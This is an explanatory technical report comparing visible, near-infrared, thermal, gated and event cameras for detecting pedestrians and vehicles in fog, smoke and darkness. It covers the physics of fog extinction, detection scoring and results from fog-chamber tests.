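# Visible, Thermal, Near-Infrared and Event Cameras for Detecting Pedestrians and Vehicles in Fog, Smoke and Darkness

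## What does each kind of camera record, and how is detection scored?

Cars that brake, steer or drive by themselves must first detect the people and vehicles around them. Most do so with visible cameras, which are ordinary colour cameras, and software trained on labelled pictures to recognise objects such as pedestrians and lorries. In daylight and clear air this works well enough that carmakers sell it in mass-produced cars. Fog, smoke and darkness lower the contrast between a person and the background, which makes detection harder. Engineers have therefore turned to cameras that record near-infrared light, the heat that bodies give off, or changes in brightness. Many vehicles also carry lidar, which measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. Radar measures distance with radio waves and also measures how fast an object is approaching.

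### Who is driving, and how far ahead detection must reach

The consequences of missing a pedestrian depend partly on whether a person is also watching the road. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At level 2 the car keeps its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead, but a person must watch at all times and correct its mistakes. Level 2 counts as driver assistance, as does automatic emergency braking (AEB), which acts only when a crash is imminent. At level 3 the person may look away but must take over when the system signals. At level 4 nobody has to watch while the vehicle drives itself inside its operational design domain, meaning the places, weather and light for which its maker designed it. If it leaves that domain, it must bring itself to safety.

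The permitted operating conditions for both kinds of system have often excluded bad weather. Zhang, Carballo and colleagues (2021), in *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, report that General Motors prohibited the use of Super Cruise, its level 2 system, in rain, fog, ice or snow, and that a driverless shuttle at the University of Michigan stopped running whenever its wipers had to work continuously. Fog also weakens human supervision as a safeguard, because the driver's eyes use the same wavelengths as the visible camera.

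Whoever is in charge, detection has to come early enough for the car to stop. A car at speed v covers a distance vt during the delay t before the brakes act, and a further v²/2a while it slows at a constant rate a:

d = vt + v²/2a

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and hard braking on a dry road (7 m/s²), a car travelling at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) covers 8.3 m before the brakes act and 19.8 m afterwards, about 28 m in all. At 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), it covers 13.9 m and then 55.1 m, about 69 m in all. At that speed, if the system detects a pedestrian only 50 m away, the car is still travelling at about 59 km/h when it reaches them.

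Both distances are best cases. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the carmaker Stellantis and German research institutes, gives 22 m in a similar calculation for a car at 30 km/h, where the formula above gives 9 m. It assumes a friction coefficient of only 0.3, as on a slippery road, and adds 6 m for the car's length and a safety gap. With that friction value, the two stopping distances grow from 28 m to about 56 m and from 69 m to about 145 m. Roads are often wet in fog, so 28 m and 69 m are the minimum ranges a sensor should reach.

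### Visible and near-infrared cameras

A visible camera records light that objects reflect, at wavelengths of about 0.4 to 0.7 micrometres. The lens focuses that light on a silicon chip with millions of photodiodes. A photon with enough energy frees an electron in the silicon, and the resulting current is close to proportional to the brightness at that point. Each pixel sits under a red, green or blue filter so that the camera can record colour, and another filter blocks infrared light, which would distort the colours.

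Visible cameras depend on reflected light, which at night comes mostly from street lamps and the car's own headlamps. *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Li, Moreau and Ibanez-Guzman, 2022) puts the maximum reach of low beams at around 60 m because of the rules against dazzling other drivers. By the stopping formula, a car travelling faster than about 92 km/h cannot stop within that distance. High beams reach past 150 m, but drivers may not use them continuously. Fog droplets and smoke particles scatter light on its way to the lens, so distant objects fade into the haze.

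A near-infrared (NIR) camera is nearly the same device as a colour camera. Silicon responds to wavelengths up to about 1.1 micrometres, so an engineer can convert a colour camera by removing its infrared-blocking filter. An NIR camera also records reflected light, which comes from the sun by day. At night it needs its own lamp, because people emit almost no radiation at these wavelengths. According to Planck's law, which gives the radiation of a warm body at each wavelength, a body at 37°C emits roughly a million billion times less at 0.9 micrometres than at 10.

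The lamp is usually a set of light-emitting diodes at 850 or 940 nanometres. Silicon is more sensitive at 850 (one sensor that Li and colleagues describe converts 70% of photons at 850 and 50% at 940), but people can see an 850-nanometre lamp glow deep red in the dark. Makers now prefer 940, which is invisible and subject to less than half as much interference from sunlight. NIR is cheap and keeps much of what a visible image contains, including lane markings and the text on signs.

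Gated cameras flash a very short pulse of NIR light and open the shutter only when light from a chosen distance is due back. Light reflected from 69 m away returns after 0.46 microseconds, so a shutter that opens just before then blocks most of the glare from nearer fog. Short-wave infrared (SWIR) cameras record mostly reflected light at about 1 to 2.5 micrometres, beyond the range of silicon detectors. They need a more expensive detector material, which has kept them rare in cars.

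### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records radiation that objects emit, at about 8 to 14 micrometres, so it needs no light source. Everything on a road is warm enough to radiate in this band. Li and colleagues place most of the human body's output near 12 micrometres, while Wien's law, which gives the peak wavelength for a given temperature, puts the peak nearer 9.3. Both values are well inside the band. A pedestrian stands out because their radiation differs from the background's. On a warm day that difference can shrink to nothing, which is called thermal crossover. Thermal images also show lane markings and road signs poorly, because the paint is about as warm as the surface under it.

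A thermal camera's sensor is normally an uncooled microbolometer. Each pixel is a tiny membrane, insulated from the chip below. Incoming radiation warms the membrane and changes its electrical resistance, which the circuit measures. Detectors that count photons directly perform better, but they need cryogenic cooling, which costs too much for an ordinary car.

The membrane in a thermal camera's pixel takes time to warm. *VisionSIM* (2026), a simulator of robot cameras, models each pixel as a small heat store with a time constant of 5 to 15 milliseconds. When the scene changes suddenly, the pixel gets 63% of the way to its new value in one time constant and 95% in three, so fast-moving hot objects leave a smear.

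Thermal cameras also have fewer pixels than visible cameras. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) found that the predominant format in nine collections of thermal footage of drones was 640 × 512 pixels, about a third of a megapixel. The best automotive visible cameras already had eight megapixels by 2022. The gap is closing slowly. In June 2026 Teledyne FLIR announced an uncooled thermal module with 1280 × 1024 pixels, according to a company release published by sUAS News, *Teledyne FLIR OEM Launches Boson SX8* (2026).

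Carmakers have sold infrared night vision since 2000, when General Motors put a thermal system on the Cadillac DeVille. Toyota followed in 2002 with a NIR camera and infrared lamps. Honda introduced a thermal system in 2004, BMW in 2005 and Peugeot in 2018. The early systems only showed the driver an image, except Honda's, which also warned the driver when its software detected a pedestrian. Cadillac dropped its first system in 2004, and Lexus dropped its NIR version in 2014. Thermal cameras nonetheless overtook NIR in this market, as Li and colleagues recount, while NIR cameras also came to be used inside the cabin to check whether drivers are watching the road.

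### Event cameras

Each pixel in an event camera works independently and sends a signal only when the brightness at that point has changed by more than a set proportion. The signal gives the pixel's position, the time to within microseconds, and whether the point grew brighter or darker. The camera outputs a stream of these signals instead of frames, with many from areas where something moves and almost none from elsewhere. Because the sensor is silicon, it depends on reflected visible and near-infrared light, as a visible camera does.

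*Neuromorphic Object Detection*, a 2026 survey by Li, Li and colleagues, reports a dynamic range of 120 decibels for event cameras and 60 for standard cameras. Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest light that a sensor can record at once, so these figures mean a million to one and a thousand to one. The comparison is somewhat unfair for cars, because the best automotive visible cameras also reach 120 decibels with special pixel designs, as Li, Moreau and Ibanez-Guzman point out. Event cameras' advantage in timing is more secure than their advantage in dynamic range.

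An event camera records only changes in brightness, so when a car carrying one waits behind another stationary car, the vehicle ahead nearly disappears from the data. Most software for these cameras loses a little of their speed because it collects events over a short window, builds something like an image from them and passes it to a conventional detector.

*DSERT-RoLL* (Cho, Kang and colleagues) describes a test car that carries visible, event and thermal cameras side by side. Simple lens geometry gives the height in pixels of a 1.7 m tall person at the two stopping distances, based on each camera's pixel count and field of view.

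| Camera | Pixels | Vertical field of view | Height at 28 m | Height at 69 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 2448 × 2048 | 66.5° | about 94 pixels | about 38 pixels |
| Event | 1280 × 720 | 65.5° | about 34 pixels | about 14 pixels |
| Thermal | 640 × 512 | 69° | about 22 pixels | about 9 pixels |

These lenses are wide, and a narrower one would put more pixels on the person but show less of the roadside. Nine pixels is very little to recognise anyone by, and a thermal camera's advantage in the dark has to make up for that. The microbolometer's lag also matters more when the person covers so few pixels. If the car turns at 20 degrees a second, a lag of 10 milliseconds smears the scene by about one pixel, and the person at 69 m is only about four pixels wide.

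### From image to boxes, and from boxes to a score

The output of any of these cameras goes to a detector, which in current systems is a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers tune these numbers on images in which people have drawn boxes around the pedestrians and vehicles. The early layers of the network turn pixels into maps of simple features, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. For each small region of the image, the detector built by Feifel and colleagues outputs a score for whether a pedestrian's centre lies there, an estimate of the pedestrian's height, and a slight correction to the position. Together these make a box with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The detector often produces several overlapping boxes for one person, so a clean-up step keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes its near-duplicates. The engineer then discards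 every box that scores below a chosen threshold. The scores rank the boxes, but boxes that score 0.9 are not guaranteed to be right 90% of the time.

To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with hand-drawn ones. A detection usually counts as a match when the area the two boxes share is more than half of the total area they cover. Suppose a pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide and the detector places a box of the same size 10 pixels to one side. The overlap is 60%, so the detection counts. At 15 pixels to one side, the overlap is 45%, and the detection is scored as both a miss and a false alarm. For the four-pixel-wide person in the thermal image, a sideways error of 1.5 pixels is enough for the detection to fail.

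A small example shows how the two standard scores work. Ten images contain five pedestrians, and a detector returns six boxes, listed here from most to least confident.

| Confidence | Correct? | Pedestrians found so far | Share of boxes correct so far (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1 of 5 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2 of 5 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | no | 2 of 5 | 0.67 |
| 0.70 | yes | 3 of 5 | 0.75 |
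| 0.50 | no | 3 of 5 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | yes | 4 of 5 | 0.67 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall, the share of pedestrians found. Each pedestrian found adds a fifth to the recall, so the area here is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67) / 5 = 0.68, or an AP of 68 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. The detector never found the fifth pedestrian, who therefore adds nothing to the area.

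Some researchers use the 50% overlap rule, while others average AP over ten overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%, as *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes. The average is lower than the 50% score for the same detector, so AP figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same rule. Papers that cover several kinds of object often report the mean AP over all of them (mAP), in which good results on cars can hide poor ones on pedestrians.

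The miss rate is the share of real pedestrians that the detector fails to report at a given rate of false alarms. *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) measures it at 0.1 false alarms per image, or one in ten images, which it treats as a reasonable working point for a real system. With the threshold at 0.6, the detector above makes exactly one false alarm and finds three of five pedestrians, a miss rate of 40%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 reduces the miss rate to 20% but adds a second false alarm.

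The miss rate is more useful than AP for judging safety, because AP sums up performance over all thresholds and a car has to run at one of them. Neither score measures how well a braking system works. A camera that takes 30 images a second would produce three false alarms a second at that working point, too many for a car to brake for each one. In practice the software has to detect the same object in several consecutive images, which uses up part of the half-second delay in the stopping formula.

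Pedestrian researchers often report a log-average miss rate, the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine false-alarm levels between 0.01 and 1 per image. This score depends as much on which pedestrians are counted as on the detector. On CityPersons, a widely used set of street photographs, Feifel and colleagues list a 2022 detector at 8.7% on the "reasonable" subset and 32.6% on heavily hidden pedestrians.

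The reasonable subset leaves out anyone less than 50 pixels tall. By Feifel and colleagues' figures for the CityPersons camera, a person drops below that height at roughly 84 m, which is beyond both stopping distances. The same rule would exclude people beyond about 53 m from the visible camera on Cho and colleagues' car, and beyond about 13 m from its thermal camera. The subset also leaves out pedestrians who are more than about a third hidden, however close they are. Every miss that counts has the same weight, whether the person is in a distant crowd or directly in front of the car. Feifel and colleagues propose scoring clearly visible pedestrians within 22 m separately, arguing that these are the ones a car is about to hit.

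## Which wavelengths get through fog and smoke, and why?

A detector can find a pedestrian only if the pedestrian looks different from the background. Fog reduces this contrast because its droplets scatter light from the pedestrian away from the camera. They also scatter light from the sky and lamps into the camera, which adds a bright haze to the image.

### How fog hides an object

Each metre of fog removes the same fraction of whatever light is left in a beam, so after a distance d the share that arrives is exp(−βd). The constant β is the extinction coefficient, which covers both scattering and absorption. The veil builds up by the same rule. In evenly lit fog, a thin slice at distance x and of thickness dx sends light of brightness βA dx towards the camera, where A is the brightness of fog so deep that nothing shows through it. That light fades by exp(−βx) on its way. Adding up all the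 slices between the camera and the pedestrian gives A(1 − exp(−βd)), so the camera records a brightness of

I = J exp(−βd) + A(1 − exp(−βd))

where J is the pedestrian's brightness in clear air. Ding, Mota and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images*, fit this model to pictures from a moving car to work out how dense the fog is.

Subtracting A from both sides gives I − A = (J − A) exp(−βd). The contrast between an object and the fog behind it therefore falls by the factor exp(−βd). This is Koschmieder's law, established in 1924.

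The law also links β to visibility. The World Meteorological Organization's *Measurement of Visibility* defines the meteorological optical range (MOR) as the distance over which a beam of lamplight falls to 5% of its strength. Setting exp(−β × MOR) to 0.05 gives MOR = 2.996/β, or roughly 3/β. Koschmieder proposed 2% as the smallest contrast the eye can detect. Aviation settled on 5% because runway markings contrast less with the ground than a dark object does with the sky. Meteorologists call it fog when droplets reduce the MOR to less than one kilometre.

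At an MOR of 50 m, β is 0.06 per metre, so a pedestrian 40 m away keeps exp(−2.4), or about 9%, of their contrast. In a wavelength band with half the extinction, the same pedestrian keeps exp(−1.2), or about 30%. Contrast falls exponentially with β, so halving β more than triples the contrast at this distance, and the gain grows with distance.

Pedestrians on a road are rarely seen against the horizon, and they are harder to pick out in front of a wall or hedge. Suppose that in clear air a pedestrian is one-tenth as bright as the deep fog, and a wall just behind them is three-tenths as bright. Through 40 m of this fog, the pedestrian appears 0.918 times as bright as the deep fog and the wall 0.936 times, a difference of 2%. In an ordinary image with 256 grey levels, that is about five levels. Software can stretch those five levels over the full scale, but this also amplifies the sensor's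 noise.

Koschmieder's law assumes that fog and light are uniform along the path. Real fog is patchy, so Ding and colleagues assume this only over short stretches of road. The law also leaves out blur, which occurs because light that droplets deflect slightly still reaches the camera, but at the wrong pixel. Lee and Shang (2016), in *Visibility*, argue that the law works only where an object of ordinary size is visible from tens of kilometres away. Their objection concerns how contrast fades for objects that fill a sizeable part of the view. It does not affect the comparison of wavelengths, which relies on the exponential loss of a narrow beam, a quantity that instruments measure directly.

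### Particle size against wavelength

The extinction coefficient of a fog is the sum, over all the droplets in a unit volume, of each droplet's cross-sectional area multiplied by an efficiency factor, Q. Q is the ratio of the light a droplet removes to the light that falls on it. Mie's theory of scattering by spheres gives Q as a function of the droplet's circumference divided by the wavelength.

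A droplet much smaller than the wavelength barely disturbs the wave, and its scattering falls with the fourth power of the wavelength. The extinction efficiency Q, the light a droplet removes from the beam divided by the light that hits it, peaks when the droplet and the wavelength are similar in size. *Light Transmission in Fog*, a 2019 study by the French research centre Cerema, finds that droplets 1 to 2 micrometres in diameter weaken visible light most and that larger droplets shift the peak into the infrared. For droplets much larger than the wavelength, Q settles at 2 whatever the wavelength, because each droplet blocks the light that hits it and diffracts an equal amount passing its edge.

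Raindrops are far larger than any wavelength a camera uses, and rain weakened visible and thermal radiation about equally when Corné and Helander Sjöblom (2019) modelled the atmosphere for the aircraft maker Saab in *Investigation of IR transmittance in different weather conditions*.

Most particles in wood smoke are much smaller than fog droplets, only a few tenths of a micrometre across. A particle 0.3 micrometres across scatters green light strongly because its circumference is 1.7 times the wavelength, but it scatters thermal radiation at 10 micrometres weakly because its circumference is only a tenth of that wavelength. Scattering of near-infrared light at 0.94 micrometres falls in between. Absorption by soot declines more slowly than scattering as wavelength increases, roughly in inverse proportion to it, so thick smoke still dims a thermal image.

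Fog droplets cover the range between, and their size depends on how the fog formed. Radiation fog forms overnight, when the ground cools the air above it, and often collects in valleys. *Light Transmission in Fog* gives its most common droplet diameters as 1 to 10 micrometres. Advection fog forms when warm, moist air moves over a colder surface, often near the sea, and can last all day. Its droplets are typically 10 to 20 micrometres in diameter. Engineers can make droplets in both size ranges in the laboratory. In *Development and Characterization of a Tabletop Fog Chamber*, Pattyn, Zenker and colleagues (2022) made fog with a mean droplet diameter of 1.6 micrometres from distilled water, and fog with two groups of droplets, around 1.7 and 12 micrometres, from salt water.

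A droplet 1 micrometre across has a circumference about a third of a 10-micrometre wavelength, so it hardly affects a thermal camera. A droplet 15 micrometres across has a circumference nearly five times the wavelength and scatters thermal radiation heavily. It also absorbs the radiation, because water is almost opaque in the thermal band. A film of water about 16 micrometres thick absorbs nearly two-thirds of the radiation at 10 micrometres, whereas visible light passes through metres of clean water.

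Fog needs very little water to hide a pedestrian. With Q at 2, a β of 0.06 per metre requires 0.03 square metres of droplet cross-section in each cubic metre of air. About 380 droplets per cubic centimetre, each 10 micrometres in diameter, provide that and contain 0.2 grams of water per cubic metre. The same mass of water in larger droplets would have less total cross-section, so it would hide less in visible light, but its extinction in the thermal band would be a larger fraction of its visible extinction.

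### How much each band loses in fog

Measurements clearly show that near-infrared light generally gets through fog no better than visible light. The Cerema team filled a 31 m test tunnel with fog and pointed a spectrometer at a halogen lamp from distances of 2.5 to 27.5 m. They used 4,456 spectra, from visible light to 2.45 micrometres, at MORs from 15 to 175 m. In the densest fog, at an MOR of 15 m, near-infrared extinction was up to 1.5 times visible extinction. In lighter fog the ratio was below 1.25. Extinction at the lidar wavelengths of 0.905 and 1.55 micrometres differed by less than 10%, so a short-wave infrared camera would offer little advantage either. Wavelengths beyond 1 micrometre did as well as visible light, or slightly better, only in light fog with very small droplets. The team had not yet compared its artificial fogs with natural ones, which may contain larger droplets,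 but larger droplets would not help near-infrared light because their Q is close to 2 in both bands.

How well thermal radiation gets through fog varies greatly. *An Analysis of Infrared and Visible Atmospheric Extinction Measurements in Europe* (Shields, 1981) examined hourly readings that a Dutch defence laboratory had taken at an air base. In mist and fog, the median extinction by airborne particles at 8 to 12 micrometres was only 0.03 to 0.06 of the visible value, but in the worst 2% of cases it was 0.7 or more. The sample overstates the advantage of thermal cameras because it includes mist with visibilities of up to 3 km, which would barely affect a driver.

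She also found that the density of the fog did not predict the ratio of infrared to visible extinction, which could be high or low in both thin mist and fog. Within one episode of less than a day, the ratio ranged from 0.2 to 1.2, probably because the droplets grew and shrank. A car therefore cannot infer the range of its thermal camera from how thick the fog looks in its visible camera's images.

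Shields also lists the ratios of thermal to visible extinction in a standard atmospheric model of the time. They are 0.24 and 0.68 for two radiation fogs and about 1.24 for two advection fogs. With these ratios, Koschmieder's law gives thermal ranges at an MOR of 50 m that can be compared with dry-road stopping distances of 28 m from 60 km/h and 69 m from 100 km/h.

| Band and fog | Extinction relative to visible | Distance at which 5% of contrast remains | Contrast left at 28 m | Contrast left at 69 m |
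|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, any fog | 1 | 50 m | 19% | 2% |
| Near-infrared, highest ratio in lighter fog | 1.25 | 40 m | 12% | under 1% |
| Thermal, radiation fog, lower ratio | 0.24 | about 210 m | 67% | 37% |
| Thermal, radiation fog, higher ratio | 0.68 | 74 m | 32% | 6% |
| Thermal, advection fog | 1.24 | 40 m | 12% | under 1% |

At 60 km/h on a dry road, every band keeps at least 10% of the contrast at the distance where the car must start to react. At 100 km/h, only the thermal camera keeps more than 5%, and only in radiation fog. On a slippery road, the stopping distances are 56 m and 145 m, and only the most favourable thermal case keeps more than 5% at 145 m.

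The 5% threshold is based on human vision, so these distances are useful for comparing bands but are not limits for a camera. A thermal camera can work with less than 5% contrast because its noise is low compared with the temperature difference between a person and the background. If a pedestrian is 10 degrees warmer than the background and 3% of that difference reaches the camera, the remaining 0.3 degrees is several times the noise of a good uncooled sensor. But the sensor also has to resolve the person, and the thermal camera on Cho and colleagues' test car captures a pedestrian at 69 m with only nine pixels.

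### Do thermal cameras see through fog?

Thermal radiation can pass almost unhindered through very dense fog only if the droplets are small compared with 10 micrometres, and in advection fog they are not. People who use thermal cameras nevertheless often say that thermal radiation gets through fog, and *Optimising observing strategies for monitoring animals using drone-mounted thermal infrared cameras* (2018) concludes that even very dense fog does not significantly affect its transmission. In the fog that paper models, visible light loses half its strength in about 1 m, which corresponds to an MOR of only 4 m.

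Corné and Helander Sjöblom show how much the result depends on that assumption. They calculated the maximum distance at which a thermal camera could detect a target 2 degrees warmer than its background in each of the two kinds of fog in a newer atmospheric model.

| Visibility | Thermal range in radiation fog | Thermal range in advection fog |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 190 m | 54 m |
| 200 m | 780 m | 210 m |
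| 350 m | 1,300 m | 370 m |
| 550 m | 2,100 m | 580 m |

In radiation fog the thermal camera reaches almost four times as far as the eye, but in advection fog it gains practically nothing. The fourfold gain is partly due to a looser threshold for the thermal camera. The modelled camera can resolve 0.02 degrees, so a target counts as visible when 1% of its 2-degree temperature difference survives, compared with the 5% used to define meteorological optical range (MOR). With a 5% threshold for both, the thermal range at a visibility of 50 m would be roughly 125 m in radiation fog and 35 m in advection fog.

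The camera maker FLIR is more pessimistic about dense fog than the thesis. Its *Can Thermal Imaging See Through Fog and Rain?* reports that a thermal camera sees about four times as far as the eye at a visual range of 610 m, but that there is virtually no difference at 305 m or less. FLIR sells thermal cameras, so it has no motive to understate their performance. The figures come from *Simulation of infrared detection range at fog conditions for Enhanced Vision Systems* (Beier and Gemperlein, 2004), a German Aerospace Center study that calculated ranges for pilots on a landing approach. The two results are compatible if the densest fogs in that study had large droplets, because the thesis also finds no gain in large-droplet fog. This is only the most likely explanation, since FLIR does not state which droplets it assumed in its densest case.

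Field measurements support the idea that the advantage of longer wavelengths depends on droplet size. In *Optical sensing during low visibility conditions* (2019), Steinvall, Svedbrand and Svensson pointed cameras covering the visible to thermal bands at contrast boards 0.5, 1 and 2 km away in natural fog, haze and precipitation. Longer wavelengths got through haze and small-droplet fog better than shorter ones, but in dense fog, rain and snow, transmission hardly depended on wavelength.

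Cameras on cars may see through fog somewhat better than cameras on aircraft. *Vertical Structure in Atmospheric Fog and Haze*, a study of balloon measurements in West Germany in 1976, found that the concentration of droplets with radii above 4 micrometres rose markedly over the first 150 m above the ground. A car drives at the bottom of that layer, where fewer large droplets lie between it and a pedestrian. This is a reason to measure fog at road level, but it is not enough to support the general claim.

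Moisture from cold air can also condense on a thermal camera's lens in fog, and according to the drone study this will significantly reduce image quality. Water vapour in the air matters little at road distances. In Corné and Helander Sjöblom's clear-weather calculation, 82% of thermal radiation passed through about 1.1 km of air, which implies a loss of about 1% over 69 m.

### Headlights, infrared lamps and gating

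The veil in Koschmieder's model comes from daylight, but at night most of the veil comes from lamps, including the car's own. Headlamp light has to cross the fog twice, so a pedestrian 40 m away at an MOR of 50 m returns exp(−4.8), or 0.8%, of the light they would in clear air. By day, with light arriving from all around, the figure was 9%.

Fog close to the car scatters headlamp light back into the camera, an effect called backscatter. The beam is strongest there, and little fog lies in the way to weaken it. Per metre of depth, fog 5 m away returns over 4,000 times as much headlamp light as fog 40 m away. High beams mostly add to this backscatter, so drivers see better with dipped beams or with fog lamps mounted low, beneath their line of sight.

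A near-infrared lamp does not dazzle other drivers, so a car can run it at full strength all the time, but the nearest fog droplets still scatter its light back into the camera, as they do with headlights. Fog weakens near-infrared light at least as much as it weakens visible light, and the lamp's light must cross the fog twice. In fog, a near-infrared camera with a steady lamp therefore gains little or nothing over headlights. A thermal camera avoids this backscatter because it needs no lamp, and the radiation it detects crosses the fog only once.

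A gated camera avoids most of the backscatter because its shutter is still closed when light from the nearest fog arrives. If the shutter opens 0.17 microseconds after the pulse and closes after 0.6, the camera records only light returning from about 25 to 90 m away. At an MOR of 50 m, if the lamp's beam and the camera's view overlap from 5 m onwards, more than 99% of the backscatter comes from fog closer than 25 m, and the closed shutter blocks it. The pulse must be short, since one lasting 0.1 microseconds blurs the edge of the gate by 15 m. To cover a whole road, the camera repeats the pulse and exposure with different delays and adds up the faint returns from many pulses for each image.

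Gating cannot restore the light lost to fog. At this density, only about one part in 4,000 of the clear-air signal returns from a pedestrian 69 m away, and eye-safety rules limit how strong the pulse can be. Sunlight is continuous, so the fog also scatters it into the camera from every distance while the shutter is open. A very short exposure and a filter matched to the lamp's wavelength reduce this light but do not eliminate it. In Steinvall and colleagues' trial, the active near-infrared camera gave the best results of all when daylight was low, but by day the background light dominated its laser.

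### Smoke, and the heat of a fire

Cool smoke drifting across a road is the easiest case for a thermal camera. *A Survey on Infrared Image and Video Sets* (2022) recommends the long-wave thermal band over the 3-to-8-micrometre band for imaging through smoke. A sales video by the camera maker Infiniti Optics, *Long Range 15km See Through Smoke/Haze Thermal Infrared*, shows a mountain 15 km away through wildfire smoke in Canada. Near-infrared gets through some of the smoke and thermal gets through more, as expected from the particle sizes. The company chose the scene, and a mountain is much larger than a pedestrian, but the order of the bands is credible. In thin smoke, unlike in fog, near-infrared has a real advantage over visible light. When smoke mixes with fog, the droplets again limit the range of a thermal camera.

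Smoke near a fire is hot, and because it absorbs thermal radiation, it also emits it. For a thermal camera, the veil in Koschmieder's equation is then the glow of the smoke itself. For example, suppose a layer of smoke at 200°C absorbs 10% of thermal radiation, and a pedestrian behind it has a surface temperature of 32°C against a background at 20°C. By Planck's law at 10 micrometres, the smoke adds about three and a half times as much radiation as the difference between the pedestrian and the background seen through it. An even glow would leave the pedestrian's outline intact, but smoke is uneven, and its brighter and darker patches can easily hide a person. DirectIndustry, a trade site, also warns that hot smoke can emit infrared radiation that hides the target.

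Fog also emits thermal radiation, but this does much less harm because the droplets are about as warm as the air and the ground. *Visibility Restoration in Infra-Red Images* (2020) therefore treats fog in a thermal image as simple attenuation, but notes that warm air can add a thermal veil.

Flames can make a pedestrian hard to see in a thermal image even when the air between the camera and the pedestrian is clear. If the camera spreads 256 grey levels evenly from a background at 20°C to flames at 600°C, the pedestrian differs from the background by fewer than two levels. Software that adjusts contrast region by region can recover some of the lost detail, but it cannot help if the fire has warmed the road and walls to the temperature of the pedestrian's clothes, which causes thermal crossover.

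## What have tests in fog and smoke shown?

Based on the extinction figures, a thermal camera should detect people much farther away than a visible camera in fog with small droplets, but hardly any farther in fog with large ones. NIR and SWIR cameras should gain very little over visible cameras in either. These predictions are hard to test outdoors because natural fog is rare and changes within minutes, so most teams have used fog chambers. The most used is Cerema's 30 m hall in Clermont-Ferrand, where operators can produce fog at any MOR from 10 to 1,000 m.

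In Cerema's detection tests, the length of the hall meant that the pedestrian never stood more than 25 m from the camera. According to the stopping formula, a car that detects someone at 25 m can stop in time from about 56 km/h on a dry road, or from about 39 km/h on a slippery one. The results therefore apply to town speeds and have to be extrapolated to faster roads.

### Comparing the bands side by side

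The French public project AWARE looked for the best band for a low-cost, all-weather sensor for cars and aircraft. The team ran visible, NIR, SWIR and thermal cameras simultaneously, in an artificial fog tunnel and outdoors, and compared how well they showed pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and lanes (Pinchon, *All-Weather Vision for Automotive Safety*, 2019). Later researchers cite the project's conclusion that the thermal band was best for detecting pedestrians, cyclists and animals in bad weather.

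Simultaneous recording is a strength because every camera captures the same person through the same fog. Cerema staff played the pedestrians, so the thermal camera recorded real body heat. But the comparison also reflects differences between the four cameras' lenses and sensors, and a carmaker cannot tell from a ranking how many pedestrians the best camera would still miss.

Judd, Thornton and Richards (2019), in *Automotive sensing*, found a similar ranking in another chamber. Light to moderate fog affected the thermal camera much less than it did the visible camera, the SWIR camera, a low-resolution lidar and a mid-wave infrared camera, which records heat radiation at shorter wavelengths of about 3 to 5 micrometres. They judged the images by eye and called for more chamber tests. In *Testing sensors in fog to make future transportation safer*, Sandia National Laboratories, a US government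 research organisation, describes tests it ran with Teledyne FLIR on the same five kinds of sensor. Teledyne FLIR, which sells thermal cameras, concluded that they can detect and classify pedestrians in most fog.

Sandia's chamber allows longer distances than Cerema's. *Perception Testbed Fog Chamber Data Documentation* (2021) lists recordings that a NASA team made there with a visible camera, a thermal camera and a lidar. One recording lasts more than 40 minutes, with the target 46 m away. The target was a standard resolution chart heated to 60°C, far warmer than a clothed person. The documentation contains no detection scores.

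### How dense fog must be to defeat a thermal camera

Rivera Velázquez, Khoudour and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Thermal Imaging Performance under Extreme Foggy Conditions*, looked for the fog density at which a thermal camera stops working. They placed four ADASKY thermal cameras in the Cerema hall, each with 640 × 480 pixels but a different angle of view (18°, 30°, 60° or 90°). A pedestrian and a parked electric car stood 10, 15, 20 or 25 m away while the MOR varied between 10 and 160 m. The team ran the images through YOLOv5s, a small object detector trained only on ordinary colour photographs.

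The table gives the share of images in which the detector found the pedestrian, as a range from the worst of the four distances to the best.

| MOR | 18° lens | 30° lens | 60° lens | 90° lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0–22% | 0–10% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 m | 59–100% | 29–84% | 0–40% | 0% |
| 13 m | 91–100% | 57–100% | 2–58% | 0–12% |
| 14 m | 96–100% | 100% | 10–91% | 0–8% |
| 16–20 m | 100% | 100% | 96–100% | 0–46% |
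| 51–160 m | 100% | 100% | 92–100% | 30–100% |

The 18° camera found the pedestrian in at least 90% of images at every distance once the MOR was 13 m or more. The 30° camera did so from 14 m and the 60° camera from 16 m. The 90° camera fell short even in the lightest fog, where it found the pedestrian in only 46% of images at 25 m. The main reason is probably the pedestrian's small size in the image, and it cannot be fog. If the stated angles are horizontal, a person 1.7 m tall at 25 m is about 137 pixels tall through the 18° lens and 22 through the 90° lens. The thermal camera on Cho and colleagues' test car also has a very wide lens, so the 13 m figure is a poor guide to how that camera would perform.

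The scoring was generous. An image counted as a success if the detector drew a box in the area around the target, whatever its label or confidence, so a pedestrian labelled as a dog counted as found. False alarms elsewhere in the image did not affect the score. The 100% scores also come from many images of one person in one hall, which is much weaker evidence than the same score on a hundred different pedestrians.

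In other respects, the test put the cameras at a disadvantage. The two sections of the hall averaged 30°C and 37°C while the team filmed heated plates for another part of the study, so a person would hardly have been warmer than the walls. The detector had not been trained on thermal images, and it received each picture compressed to 256 grey levels instead of the camera's full 14-bit output. A detector trained on thermal images might do better in colder conditions.

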